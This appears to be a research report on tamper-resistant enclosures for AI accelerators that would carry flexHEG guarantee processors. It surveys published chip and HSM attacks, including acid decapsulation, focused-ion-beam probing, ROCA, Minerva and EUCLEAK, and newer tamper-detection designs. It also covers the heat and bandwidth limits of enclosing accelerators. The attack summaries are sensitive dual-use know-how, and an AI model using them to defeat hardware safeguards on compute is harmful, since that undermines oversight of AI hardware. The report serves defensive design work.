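According to Anderson, pay-television pirates in the 1990s dissolved chips' packaging with nitric acid and placed fine needles on the internal wiring to record the data passing through. In 1995 the chipmaker STM responded by adding a shield, a zigzag sensor line across the top of the chip. If someone cut the line, the chip detected the break when it next powered up and overwrote its keys.

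Attackers got around such shields with a focused ion beam machine, which can cut and deposit material on a scale of tens of nanometres. They drilled through the shield to the wire they wanted, filled the hole with insulator, drilled a narrower hole through the insulator and filled that with metal. This gave them a contact on the surface without breaking the sensor line. Universities and materials laboratories have these machines, and anyone can rent one for about $100 an hour.

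In 2010 the American reverse engineer Christopher Tarnovsky announced that he had broken into an Infineon security chip of a kind used in PCs. He had removed its packaging with acid and tapped its internal wiring with a needle.

Newer methods read a chip's memory directly. In 2016 Franck Courbon, Sergei Skorobogatov and Chris Woods used a scanning electron microscope to read the 256K of permanent memory in a typical security chip, with about half a dozen wrong bits. Chinese companies will reconstruct a chip's circuits for about 30 cents a gate, or $30,000 for a typical smart card with 100,000 gates. An attacker pays for this once per model, and after that copying another card costs only as much as reading its memory.

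A battery doesn't guarantee safety either. In 2018 Skorobogatov exposed the battery-powered chip in a Vasco Digipass 270, a small security token, by etching away some of the material with acid while masking the rest. Anderson takes this as proof that a good laboratory can attack a live circuit protected by wires set in epoxy. IBM used that kind of protection in the 1980s, before moving to printed membranes. Among the published cases here, this is the closest to a physical defeat of an HSM-style enclosure, although the Digipass is a much simpler product than a 4758.

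Attackers can also strip a chip layer by layer and read the fuses that store its key. Anderson considers this of limited interest when every device has a different key, because the attack destroys the device. The attack might be more useful against a flexHEG whose guarantee processor is a separate small chip. If the accelerator could be made to run without the small chip, the holder could destroy that chip, keep the accelerator and sign false reports with the stolen attestation key. Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator chip would prevent this. Petrie and Aarne say this design would give the best security, but expect it to take years of preparation for each type of accelerator.

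### Certified chips with weak keys

Most published flaws in security chips don't involve probing the chip. Švenda's *Lessons learned from blackbox analyses of software and hardware cryptographic implementations* (2025) lists 26 flaws published between 1996 and 2025. Eleven are side channels, such as timing or power use, ten are logic errors, one combines the two, and four involve physically disturbing the chip so that it makes a mistake. The list is incomplete and omits Tarnovsky's attack, for example. Three flaws especially relevant to attestation keys are ROCA and EUCLEAK, which are on the list, and Minerva, which Švenda describes separately.

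ROCA, published in 2017, was a flaw in how Infineon's chips created RSA keys. The security of an RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers, which a chip should choose at random. Infineon's software chose only primes of the form *k* × *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*), where *M* is a fixed number, which left far fewer possibilities to search. An attacker needed only the public key, which the owner gives to everyone. Švenda estimates that one processor would need more than six quadrillion years to break a properly random 2,048-bit key but 140 years to break an Infineon key of that length, or seven weeks with 1,000 processors.

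The flaw affected between one and two billion chips, including a quarter or more of the world's trusted platform modules (security chips for PCs). It had been in products since at least 2012, and some of the affected products had FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria certificates. Švenda's group at Masaryk University found it after comparing more than 60 million fresh keys from 22 software libraries and 16 types of smart card. The Infineon keys stood out as a group, a pattern that an evaluator testing one product at a time might never have noticed.

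Minerva, which the same group published in 2019, affected the Athena IDProtect smart card. The card used a fresh secret number for each signature and finished slightly sooner when that number was short. An attacker who timed a few thousand signatures could use the fastest ones to calculate the signing key, within 20 to 30 minutes in total. The card had a FIPS 140-2 certificate and a Common Criteria certificate from 2012. Its developers had used a fast multiplication routine that lacked protection against timing attacks.

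EUCLEAK, published by the security company NinjaLab in 2024, was an electromagnetic leak from another piece of Infineon software. It affected the YubiKey 5 login token and the YubiHSM 2, a very small HSM. Švenda says an attacker has to observe about 40 signatures. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations.

A flexHEG would sign its reports with the same kinds of keys. An enclosure can stop an attacker from reading a key inside the chip, but not from guessing a predictable key or working it out from how long the chip takes to sign.

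### Which attacks penetrated an enclosure?

The table groups the main cases by how the defence failed. The last column covers penetration of the module's enclosure or, for a single chip, its packaging and circuits.

| Target | What failed | What the attacker needed | Physically penetrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4758, 2001 | Permitted commands | A corrupt insider, 10 minutes of access, a $995 board and a few days | No |
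| Luna CA3 | Software that controlled key export | Reverse engineering of the key token's software | No |
| SafeNet ProtectServer, 2019 | Memory errors and the firmware signature check | Control of the host server | No |
| Infineon chips, 2017 (ROCA) | Key generation | A public key and 140 processor-years | No |
| Athena IDProtect, 2019 (Minerva) | Timing of signatures | Thousands of signatures and up to 30 minutes | No |
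| Infineon chips, 2024 (EUCLEAK) | Electromagnetic leakage | About 40 signatures and a probe close to the chip | No contact with the circuits |
| Shielded test processors, 2026 | Reflected radio signals | A probe near the shield and a second device to practise on | No, and the attack revealed programs, not keys |
| Infineon PC security chip, 2010 | Packaging and on-chip shield | Acid, a needle and specialist skill | Yes |
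| Permanent memory in security chips, 2016 | Memory that keeps its data without power | A scanning electron microscope | Yes |
| Vasco Digipass 270, 2018 | Wires in epoxy | Acid, masking and a good laboratory | Yes, while the battery was running |

None of the attacks that got inside was on an HSM or any Level 4 module. This supports Anderson's verdict, but it is much weaker evidence that a Level 4 enclosure would stop a determined attacker today.

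### How much does the lack of a published Level 4 breach prove?

A lack of published attacks on Level 4 enclosures is stronger evidence that none has succeeded if a successful attack would be likely to become public. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that somebody has broken into a Level 4 enclosure. If 90% of successful attackers would publish, hearing of no attack should lower that estimate to about 9%. If 20% would publish, the estimate should fall only to about 44%.

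For Level 4 modules, the chance of publication is probably closer to the lower figure, because there are only a few designs and researchers rarely get to work on them. Ledger points out that HSMs are expensive and sit in secure rooms, so security teams seldom evaluate them and there is almost no independent information about how good they are. Švenda says that even with smart cards, which are cheap, researchers can usually obtain only models one or two generations old.

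Makers also keep their designs secret. According to *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021), this is why outsiders can learn so little about how tamper protection works or has been attacked. Švenda adds that certification encourages the secrecy, because a maker that publishes its design could get a lower rating for the same product under Common Criteria's points system.

Vendors and evaluation laboratories can see the full design, but they have the least reason to publish flaws. Vendors working alone found only three of Švenda's 26 flaws, and he thinks they have probably found many others and kept quiet. Laboratories also want to keep their customers, and he doubts that an evaluation of about four weeks leaves time for creative attacks. A university group or a state, by contrast, can spend years on one device.

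Attackers have also had little need to break into these enclosures. Ten minutes of commands were enough to defeat a 4758, so there was little reason to spend months drilling into one. If designers of AI hardware secure the software well, more attackers will turn to the enclosure, and the record so far provides little evidence of how well it would resist them.

The strongest evidence for the enclosures is still that Anderson's group failed to break the 4758's hardware. The researchers had expertise in physics, mathematics and banking, and friendly manufacturers sometimes gave them competitors' products to break. But they stopped in 2005, and attackers have better tools now, though not all of these would help. For example, the electron microscope method reads memory that keeps its data without power, but the 4758 erased the keys in its battery-backed memory when its alarm went off.

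Hardware wallets, small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys, show how the evidence could improve. Švenda's group built a test rig for more than 25 of them, with robots to press the buttons, and collected 100,000 random values and signatures. They found almost nothing wrong. Švenda credits the wallets' narrow interfaces, safe default settings and good open-source code, which other makers could copy and correct. Some of the wallets had been independently audited but had neither FIPS 140 nor Common Criteria certificates. The scarcity of known flaws is stronger evidence of security because outsiders could buy the wallets, read the code and look for flaws. The flexHEG proposal also calls for an open design that outsiders can check, though its enclosure would need the same scrutiny as its code.

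Attacks by states are the hardest to learn about. Anderson recounts that GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, broke into the systems Gemalto used to load keys into SIM cards and copied the keys for millions of cards. GCHQ did not need to open any cards, and the public knows about the operation only because Edward Snowden leaked it. A state that had found a way into a Level 4 enclosure would have strong reason to keep it secret, especially if it expected the same enclosure to be used on its own AI chips.

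## Which newer designs do without the battery or the fine mesh?

A conventional HSM enclosure needs a battery to keep its alarm running and a fine mesh to catch small holes. Researchers have tried four ways to drop one of these requirements, but none of them drops both:

- A capacitive cover supplies the module's key itself, so it needs no battery, but its mesh has to be very fine.
- A radio inside the case replaces the mesh but still needs a battery.
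- A monitor that times echoes can use a cheap mesh from an ordinary circuit-board factory.
- A spinning mesh can be coarse, but it has to keep spinning.

### A cover that supplies the key

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or material with random manufacturing differences that a device measures to produce a secret key. If a module's cover is the PUF, the key doesn't exist in readable form while the power is off, and damaging the cover also damages the key.

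Immler and colleagues built an envelope of this kind in 2018 and a flat cover in 2019. The cover is a flexible circuit board 14 cm square, with 16 transmitting tracks on one layer and 16 receiving tracks on the next. Each transmitting track crosses each receiving track about 1,800 times, and every crossing acts as a capacitor. The total capacitance between each such pair of tracks is about 50 picofarads. Etching leaves the tracks slightly uneven, so this total varies at random by a few tens of femtofarads, or less than a thousandth.

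The module turns these variations into a key in four steps:

1. It sends opposite sine waves down two neighbouring transmitting tracks and measures the current in one receiving track. If the two capacitances are *C* and *C* + Δ*C*, the current is proportional to *C* − (*C* + Δ*C*) = −Δ*C*. The large shared part cancels, which leaves only the random difference. Eight pairs of transmitting tracks and 16 receiving tracks give 128 differences.
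2. It subtracts each pair's average from that pair's 16 values, which removes much of the effect of temperature.
3. It sorts each value into one of 40 numbered intervals, each about 6.6 femtofarads wide.
4. It combines the interval numbers with data stored at the factory, corrects any errors and recovers the key.

*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes the last step. At the factory, the module chooses a random key and adds redundancy to turn it into a longer codeword. It then adds the codeword to the interval numbers and stores only the sums. If one symbol is 7 and the matching value falls in interval 12, the module stores 19. At the next start-up it measures 12 again, subtracts it from 19 and gets 7. If drilling has moved the value to interval 25, the module gets the wrong symbol, −6 (or 34 if the numbers wrap around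 from 39 to 0).

While the module is running, its keys are in ordinary memory, so it keeps measuring the cover and erases the keys if the readings change. It also checks for cut or shorted tracks. One scan of all 128 differences takes about 38 milliseconds, and the measuring circuit uses 0.6 watts.

### What drilling does to the key

A 0.3 mm hole cuts at least one transmitting and one receiving track. Cutting the transmitting track affects 16 of the 128 values and cutting the receiving track affects eight, with one value in common, so at least 23 values change. Immler and colleagues estimate that an attacker would then have to guess at least 80 bits. In practice, holes often changed more values. One changed 47, and another, near the start of a transmitting track, changed all but one.

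The researchers also drilled a 5 mm hole and reconnected the four severed tracks with very thin copper wire, but 18 values were still wrong. At an estimated 3.46 bits per value, that leaves about 62 bits to guess. After they repaired a 0.3 mm hole, only eight values were wrong, which leaves 28 bits, or about 200 million possibilities. An ordinary computer could search those quickly. Immler and colleagues concede that neither search is computationally infeasible.

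A real attacker would have a harder job. For the 5 mm hole, the researchers had opened the target chip in advance, left out the heat sink and repaired the inner tracks before fitting the cover. An attacker would also have to extract the measurements of the undamaged values through the hole. A separate check on total capacitance would have caught all seven attacks they describe, including both repairs. But the total doesn't contribute to the key, so this check helps only if the attacker can't disable it.

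The researchers aimed for security comparable to FIPS 140-2 Level 3, not Level 4, and they did not try every attack. They took X-ray images of the mesh through its copper shield but couldn't work out the capacitances from them. They had no suitable tool for patching a hole with a piece of another cover, and they make no claim about solvents.

Tools for small holes have also turned out to be better than they assumed in 2019, when they dismissed laser drilling as impractical and expected probe needles to be too thick for a 0.3 mm hole. Garb and colleagues accept that lasers can make holes as narrow as tens of micrometres, and put the shafts of the smallest commercial needles below 0.1 mm. Their design relies on the depth of the casing to keep such needles away from the chips, since the tips are only 3.3 to 5 mm long.

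### How error correction can help the attacker

The module needs error correction because its readings vary from one start-up to the next. Even at room temperature, each value has up to a 0.1% chance of landing in the wrong interval, so with 128 values, up to one start-up in eight would fail without correction. Immler and colleagues tested three covers between −20°C and +60°C and typically found fewer than three to five wrong values, but their best repair of a damaged cover left only eight wrong. A code that corrects five errors but not eight therefore has a narrow margin. An attacker can improve the odds by working at the temperature at which the factory first measured the cover, because the code then has no temperature errors to correct and its full capacity is available to correct the damage.

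The margin may be even narrower. Immler and colleagues report that temperature changes shifted the values in one representative group by less than 130 measurement units, about a quarter of an interval. Garb and colleagues analysed data from the same study and found shifts of up to 1,500 units, or three intervals, at 60°C, though most were below 700.

One solution is to correct only small errors, since heat tends to move a value to a neighbouring interval while drilling can move it much further. Garb and colleagues instead use the wiretap channel, a model in which a sender wants to reach a legitimate receiver over a fairly clear line while an eavesdropper listens on a noisier one. Here, the clear line corresponds to measuring the intact cover, where only noise and temperature affect the result, and the noisier line corresponds to measuring the cover after drilling. The designer adds randomness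 to the code so that the key can be recovered at the intact cover's error rate but is almost completely hidden at the drilled cover's.

A simplified case with binary symbols shows how much secrecy is available. If a fraction *p* of the bits are wrong, the uncertainty per bit is

*h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The most secrecy any code can provide is *h*(*p*₂) − *h*(*p*₁) per bit, where *p*₁ is the error rate of an intact cover and *p*₂ that of a drilled one. With *p*₁ = 5% and *p*₂ = 25%, this is 0.81 − 0.29 = 0.52. If the module has to work in a hotter place, where *p*₁ is 15%, the same drilling damage gives a *p*₂ of about 31%, and the difference falls to 0.28. Tolerating the heat therefore removes nearly half of the secrecy.

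The real cover uses larger symbols because Garb and colleagues found that binary codes describe its errors poorly. In simulation, their design achieved 100 bits of security with a 306-bit secret. That would be ample, but the figure depends on how much damage the attacker leaves. A carefully repaired hole changes fewer values, which brings the attacker's error rate closer to the legitimate one.

Kathrin Garb and colleagues had already combined the parts into a complete module, FORTRESS, in 2021. It consists of the envelope, a measuring chip and a microcontroller whose software manages the keys. The chip is about 5 mm square and measures 16 differences at once, but it is less accurate than the larger laboratory circuit. The wiretap analysis used data from the laboratory circuit, so a product with the small chip might have a smaller margin.

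FORTRESS is also easier to ship than a battery-backed module, because it can generate a new key from its envelope after it arrives. The recipient has to check that the envelope is intact first, or the module could accept an envelope that somebody had already opened.

### Radio waves inside the case

Anti-Tamper Radio needs no mesh at all. Staat and colleagues put two antennas inside a metal case and measure how a signal travels from one to the other at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so even a thin needle changes the pattern slightly. If the signal strength at one frequency was *b* when the maker set up the system and is now *a*, the change counts as

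(*a* − *b*)² / (*a*² + *b*²).

The system measures the change at each frequency with a value that is 0 for no change and approaches 1 for a very large one. It averages these values over all the frequencies and raises the alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The computer would then delete its secrets.

To test this, the researchers had a robot lower needles through holes they had drilled in the lids of two cases. In an empty aluminium box of 60 × 31 × 11 cm, the system could detect a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm deep. The second case was a working Dell server of 45 × 76 × 9 cm (about 31 litres). There they used a 1 mm needle at a depth of 40 mm and ran the test for ten days, switching the processors between idle and full load about every three hours. They first recorded 300 normal readings and discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied most.

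With the threshold set so that no normal reading caused an alarm, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. A pair of radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at only 90 to 108. These figures leave out about 50 other positions that a needle could reach but the antennas barely covered. A real product would need more antennas in those areas, or would have to keep anything worth probing out of them. The system is also weak near the walls, so an attacker might reach the underside of the server's main board through the floor of the case.

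Ten days without a false alarm is encouraging, but it is much less than the life of a server. The processors' temperature varied by more than 20°C, but the researchers did not test the cold, humidity or shocks of shipping. They also used only metal needles. A plastic needle carrying a very thin wire would disturb the radio waves less, and the researchers recommend testing this attack.

The system is also slow. One reading takes about 250 milliseconds and the researchers average ten, so each comparison uses 2.5 seconds of data, compared with 100 microseconds for the Thales mesh circuit. They hadn't optimised the speed, but a fast attacker might have time to do some damage.

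The design still needs a battery because the monitor has to run all the time, and any loss of power counts as tampering. But someone can open the case for maintenance and then record a new reference, whereas opening a case would destroy most meshes. That is convenient for a data centre, though whoever records the new reference has to be trustworthy.

### Changing how the waves bounce

An attacker who built a copy of the protected computer could measure how a needle changes the signal, then transmit a second signal that cancels the change. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) proposes defending against this with a circuit board of 64 small reflectors, each of which can reflect waves normally or upside down. If the system keeps changing the reflectors' settings, an attacker who doesn't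 know the current ones can't calculate the right cancelling signal.

They tested this in a desktop computer case of 43 × 43 × 20.5 cm, with a 0.3 mm needle inserted 20 mm deep at 250 positions. The attacker's best response was to transmit an average of the cancelling signals for many patterns. At the frequencies where the reflectors had the most effect, this hid fewer than 10% of the insertions. They calculated the cancelling signal's effect from their measurements rather than transmitting it, and assumed that the attacker could feed it straight into the receiver, which makes the attack easier.

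The reflectors also help the system detect needles when it has less radio spectrum. The original system uses 7 GHz of bandwidth, which regulators might not allow. With that bandwidth the desktop system missed no needles, but with 20 MHz at one frequency it missed 77%. Random reflector patterns reduced this to between 36% and 70%, and an optimised pattern was near the bottom of that range.

The other problem is that a computer's fans move. The table shows results for a 20 MHz signal at a different frequency, with random patterns and with a pattern the researchers optimised while the fan was running.

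| Reflector pattern | Fan | Alarm threshold | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Set with fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | On | Set with fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | Reset with fan on | 0% | 77% |
| Optimised | On | Set with fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Optimised | On | Reset with fan on | 0% | 23% |

The optimised pattern almost eliminates the effect of the fan, but the system still misses more than a fifth of the needles, which is far too many for an HSM. Using a single optimised pattern would also conflict with the defence against cancelling signals, which needs patterns that change unpredictably. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues suggest switching at random among many optimised patterns, but leave that for future work. As in the original study, the measuring equipment was outside the case, where a real attacker could reach it.

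### Echoes from a damaged mesh

Götte and Scheuermann keep the mesh but replace the resistance measurement with time domain reflectometry. Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026) describes the principle. The circuit sends a sharp pulse into the mesh and times the echoes. Together the echoes form a fingerprint of that mesh, and damage adds another echo.

This could expose a well-made bypass, which a resistance measurement can easily miss. A pulse produces an echo wherever the electrical properties of the track change, and the wire, the solder and even a probe all change them. The delay of the echo also shows where the change is. Signals travel through a circuit board at about 15 cm per nanosecond, so the 200-picosecond timing resolution that Götte and Scheuermann achieve corresponds to 3 cm of travel, or 1.5 cm of track, since the pulse must go out and return. They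 describe this as 25 times better than previous work, which would have located damage only to within about 40 cm.

Sharper pulses also make small changes easier to detect. If an attacker touches a track of impedance *Z* with a probe of capacitance *C*, and the pulse rises in time *t*, the echo is roughly *ZC*/2*t* of the original pulse. For a 50-ohm track, a 1-picofarad probe and a rise time of 200 picoseconds, that is 12.5%. If the pulse took 25 times as long to rise, the echo would be 0.5%.

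The prototype uses standard printed circuit boards instead of the special inks and plastics in the best commercial meshes, and its components cost less than €10. Tests covered several types of attack, including touching the mesh with an oscilloscope probe and soldering tiny connections to it, and a simple classification program detected them all.

The strength of that result depends on the number and variety of attempts. If there were 30 independent attempts, for example, zero misses would still be consistent with a true miss rate of about 10%. The result also doesn't cover false alarms, which years of heat, vibration and ageing could cause in a monitor this sensitive. The work is easier to check than most in this field because Götte and Scheuermann published their materials in March 2026. The journal's reviewers gave them a "Functional" badge, which means that the materials work as described,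 not that the reviewers repeated the experiments.

The design makes the mesh cheaper, but it still needs a battery to catch an attack while the computer is unplugged.

### A mesh that never stops moving

*Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) proposed the inertial HSM, in which a mesh spins around a stationary computer. An attacker with a steady hand and a microscope can bypass a track on a stationary mesh, but on a spinning one they would first have to stop the rotation or make their tools rotate with it. An accelerometer on the mesh detects any attempt to slow it down.

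Staat and colleagues give the mesh's speed as more than 500 revolutions per minute. Centrifugal acceleration is the square of the angular speed times the radius, so at 500 revolutions per minute (52.4 radians per second) and a radius of 10 cm, it is 274 m/s², about 28 times gravity. Because the speed is squared, slowing the mesh by 5% reduces the acceleration by almost 10%, which should be easy to measure.

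The speed also makes up for coarse tracks. At this radius the mesh moves at 5.2 metres per second, so a 1 cm gap passes any one point in about 2 milliseconds. If an attacker pushes a drill through the gap and leaves it there, the mesh will hit it.

Götte and Scheuermann point out that such gaps can also let air through. They suggest adding a fan, so that the enclosure could hold much more powerful computers than a conventional HSM, whose sealed mesh blocks airflow. None of the other three designs has a comparable cooling advantage. For example, the packaging for the capacitive cover has an internal heat sink, but the heat still has to leave the package.

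They built a prototype from ordinary circuit boards and an accelerometer made for cars, and judged that even this gave a useful level of security. The prototype shows that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't provide detection rates like those for the radio system. The moving parts are a weakness because bearings wear out. The module also has to treat a stopped motor as an attack, so it needs enough backup power to keep the drum spinning through every power cut.

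### Could any of them enclose a server?

Only the radio system has protected a server-sized volume in a published test. The others would have to be much larger to enclose the same Dell server.

The server has a surface area of about 9,000 square centimetres, the area of 46 of the 14 cm capacitive covers. Each measuring circuit's 0.6 watts would not be a problem, but all 46 covers would need secure seams, and a defect or false alarm in any one could disable the server. A conventional mesh with 0.5 mm tracks and gaps would need about 900 metres of track. Fast pulses fade long before travelling that far, so an echo monitor would have to switch between many shorter tracks.

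A spinning mesh would have to clear the server's corners. If it turned around the server's long axis, the drum would be at least 46 cm across, and the acceleration at its edge would be 64 times gravity at 500 revolutions per minute. A server that normally takes up two units of rack height would need at least 11 units.

| Design | Battery or constant power? | Fine mesh? | Largest published test | Maturity |
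|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitive cover | Not while switched off | Yes, 0.1 mm tracks | A cover 14 cm square | Complete small module; improved error correction tested in simulation |
| Radio | Yes | No | A 31-litre server for ten days; a 38-litre desktop case in shorter tests | Laboratory prototype with measuring equipment outside the case |
| Echo monitor | Yes, to catch attacks while unplugged | No special materials | Circuit-board meshes, not a server enclosure | Working circuit with public design files |
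| Spinning mesh | Yes, for the motor as well | No | A small prototype | Proof of concept |

The capacitive cover is the closest to a product, but it protects a circuit board rather than a server. The most plausible design for a server probably combines radio sensing throughout the case with a capacitive cover or an echo-monitored mesh around the few chips that hold keys. The radio sensing would then not have to detect every needle, but nobody has yet published a test of such a combination.

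## How far does an AI accelerator exceed what these enclosures have protected?

IBM's newest HSM card, the 4770, runs on less than 25 watts. NVIDIA's B200, which Petrie and Aarne used as their example accelerator in 2025, gives off up to 1,200 watts, and newer accelerators give off more. Heat is probably the biggest obstacle to putting an accelerator in an HSM-style enclosure. Accelerators also exchange far more data with the outside world than HSMs do, become outdated sooner, and sit in racks that technicians expect to open for repairs.

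### An HSM card beside an accelerator and a rack

The table's figures for the card come from IBM's data sheet, last updated in June 2023. The accelerator is NVIDIA's Rubin, the successor to the B200's generation, and its figures come from a preliminary NVIDIA data sheet from June 2026. The rack is a GB300 NVL72, which holds 72 accelerators of the B200's generation, and its figures come from a May 2026 product guide by Lenovo, which sells the rack.

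| | IBM 4770 card (2023) | One Rubin accelerator (2026) | GB300 rack of 72 accelerators (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 23.44 W at most | 1,800 W | 135,000 W, with peaks of 155,000 W |
| Volume | About 0.23 litres | About 3.7 litres | About 395 litres |
| Data in and out, both directions together | About 2 GB per second | About 4,000 GB per second | About 14,400 GB per second |
| Expected period of use | A decade or more | About 3 to 4 years in frontier AI | Warranty of 3 or 5 years |

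The volumes are estimates. The card's volume is based on the outline of a half-height, half-length expansion card, and IBM's sealed module is smaller than that. Each compute tray in a GB300 rack measures 43.8 × 4.4 × 76.6 cm and holds four accelerators, so the volume in the table for a single accelerator is a quarter of a tray. The rack's volume includes its 18 compute trays and nine switch trays but not the power supplies or pipes.

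The figures for how long HSMs and accelerators stay in use come from different kinds of evidence. Götte and Scheuermann say an HSM may have to run continuously for a decade or longer. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that an accelerator generation stops being useful for frontier AI 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one launches, though owners can still use it for other work.

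The scale of deployment also differs, with tens of thousands of HSMs in use worldwide and 40,000 Rubin accelerators in NVIDIA's configuration for a single 100-megawatt site.

The difference in power is growing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts the Rubin's final rating at 2,300 watts, almost twice the B200's. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025) reports plans for racks of up to 600 kilowatts in the second half of 2027, compared with about 120 kilowatts for B200 racks. IBM's card, by contrast, had the same model number in 2026 as in 2022.

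### Why a potted module suits tens of watts

A conventional HSM loses heat only by conduction through its walls, which conduct badly. Götte and Scheuermann explain that makers have trouble shaping a mesh to fit uneven components, so there is a gap of a few millimetres above the processor. Several millimetres of epoxy on top make the whole structure about a centimetre thick.

Engineers measure how well a layer blocks heat by its thermal resistance, the number of degrees by which one side gets hotter than the other for each watt that passes through. For a flat layer it is

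*R* = thickness / (conductivity × area).

Götte and Scheuermann consider a layer of heat-conducting epoxy 5 mm thick and 5 cm square, with a conductivity of 1 watt per metre per degree. Its thermal resistance is 0.005 / (1 × 0.0025), or 2 degrees per watt. If the processor can be 60 degrees hotter than the air, it can use only 30 watts. A good processor cooler with a fan has a resistance of about 0.1 degrees per watt, which would allow 600 watts.

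This works well for the 4770's 23 watts. At full power, a B200 behind the same epoxy would have to be 2,400 degrees hotter than its surroundings, so it would fail long before reaching that power.

The heat limit may also explain why HSMs are slow. Götte and Scheuermann report that the Luna HSM 790, one of Thales's best models, makes 20,000 signatures of a common type per second. A single laptop processor core makes 36,000 while using 2 watts. HSM processors could also be slow for other reasons, such as protection against timing attacks. Whatever the cause, few buyers of accelerators would accept a comparable loss of speed.

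The guarantee processor would be much easier to enclose than the accelerator it checks. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it should be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units on a chip of the B200's generation. At the same efficiency as the chip, this would take about 6 watts, which a potted module could handle. But the connections to the accelerator would then be outside the enclosure, like the data line that researchers tapped in payment terminals. FlexHEG's designers therefore want the accelerator inside too.

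### Getting a kilowatt through the wall

Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to cool an enclosed accelerator. They offer them as design ideas, without measurements.

One option is to put the protective barrier between the chip and the cold plate, the metal block through which coolant flows. The enclosure could then be as small as the chip, and an attacker would probably need a focused ion beam machine to tamper with the circuits beneath it. But the barrier has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. With the thermal conductivity and area in Götte and Scheuermann's example, even a 0.1 mm sheet would add 48 degrees at 1,200 watts and 72 degrees at 1,800 watts. To add only 10 degrees at 1,800 watts, it would have to be about 0.014 mm thick. A material that conducts heat ten times better could be ten times thicker for the same temperature rise, but the plastics and epoxies in today's meshes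 conduct heat poorly.

Another option is to enclose the cold plate as well and run the coolant pipes through the boundary. To remove 1,200 watts, water that warms by 10 degrees as it passes the chip has to flow at about 1.7 litres a minute. At 1 metre per second, that flow needs a pipe about 6 mm wide. The test figure for payment terminals assumes that a mesh will catch any hole wider than 0.3 mm, so the pipe would be a hole 20 times that width. It would also be wide enough for the tools an attacker needs to open a chip's packaging. For a whole GB300 rack, the same calculation gives two pipes about 6 cm wide, one in and one out.

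Petrie and Aarne suggest protecting this opening with a layer that lets liquid through but blocks tools. A finer layer would be more secure, but it would clog more easily and need stronger pumps. The GB300's management software already checks for leaks, and a similar sensor might detect someone draining or cutting a pipe.

The third option is a closed loop, in which coolant circulates inside the enclosure and passes its heat through a metal wall to a second stream of coolant outside. No liquid crosses the boundary, so an attacker has no open pipe to push a tool through. They could still cut through the wall, but the designers could pressurise the inner loop and treat any drop in pressure as tampering. A 1988 patent that Götte and Scheuermann found is a loose precedent. It protects a communication cable by running it through a conduit of pressurised gas.

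A closed loop also has drawbacks. It needs a pump inside the sealed part, where it is hard to repair. The inner coolant must also be warmer than the outer coolant for heat to flow out through the wall. NVIDIA designed its Rubin racks to take water at 45°C, which lets many sites cool that water with outside air instead of chillers. If the heat exchanger needed a difference of 10 degrees, the site would have to supply water at 35°C to get the same performance. That would be inconvenient in a hot climate, but a much smaller problem than a 2,400-degree difference. Of the three, the closed loop seems the most promising for anything larger than a single chip.

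Air cooling is harder to combine with a sealed box. NVIDIA's DGX B300, a server with eight accelerators, has a volume of about 193 litres. According to NVIDIA, the server's fans move 1,350 to 1,500 cubic feet of air a minute at 70% speed, enough to replace the air in the case more than three times a second. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure, while radio sensors check that the foam's shape hasn't changed. The foam would have to let all that air through without collecting too much dust.

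Liquid cooling alone would not allow a GB300 tray to be sealed, because air still carries away about 10% of the rack's heat, or 13.5 kilowatts. Rubin trays are easier to seal because liquid removes all the heat and there are no fans, cables or hoses inside.

### How much data has to cross the boundary?

The IBM card connects to its host through four lanes of an early version of PCI Express, a standard connection for expansion cards, and can transfer about 1 GB per second each way. A Rubin accelerator exchanges up to 3,600 GB per second with its neighbours over NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range connection, and its share of the rack's wider network adds about 400 GB per second. If each accelerator has its own enclosure, all of this traffic has to pass through the enclosure wall, and the guarantee processor has to encrypt it.

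Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating 900 GB of data per second would take work equal to about 3% of the 8-bit integer arithmetic capacity of the H100, an older accelerator. They assume 75 simple operations per byte.

The same calculation for a Rubin gives 108%, because its NVLink is four times as fast as the H100's and NVIDIA has cut its 8-bit integer capacity to about an eighth of the H100's in favour of other number formats. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that encryption would need its own circuits. NVIDIA already advertises a protected computing environment that covers all 72 accelerators in a Rubin rack and the NVLink connections between them. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that NVIDIA didn't claim the version available then was secure against sophisticated physical tampering.

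A larger enclosure would need less encryption because less traffic would cross its walls. If each of the 72 accelerators in a Rubin rack had its own enclosure, up to 288,000 GB per second could cross the walls in total. If one enclosure surrounded the whole rack, NVLink traffic would stay inside and at most 28,800 GB per second would cross. Petrie and Aarne also expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design, since they need less adapting to a particular chip. The main argument against larger enclosures is that they would make repairs harder.

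### How often would someone have to open the box?

Banks can treat an HSM card as disposable. Accelerator hardware is worth much more, and its makers are trying to make it easier to service. NVIDIA says technicians can assemble and service the new rack 18 times faster than the previous one and can swap a switch tray while the rack is running. At Hot Chips 2026, NVIDIA presented the time between interruptions as one of its main design goals (ServeTheHome, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). Lenovo recommends that customers who want next-day service keep spare trays on site, equal to 2% of their order.

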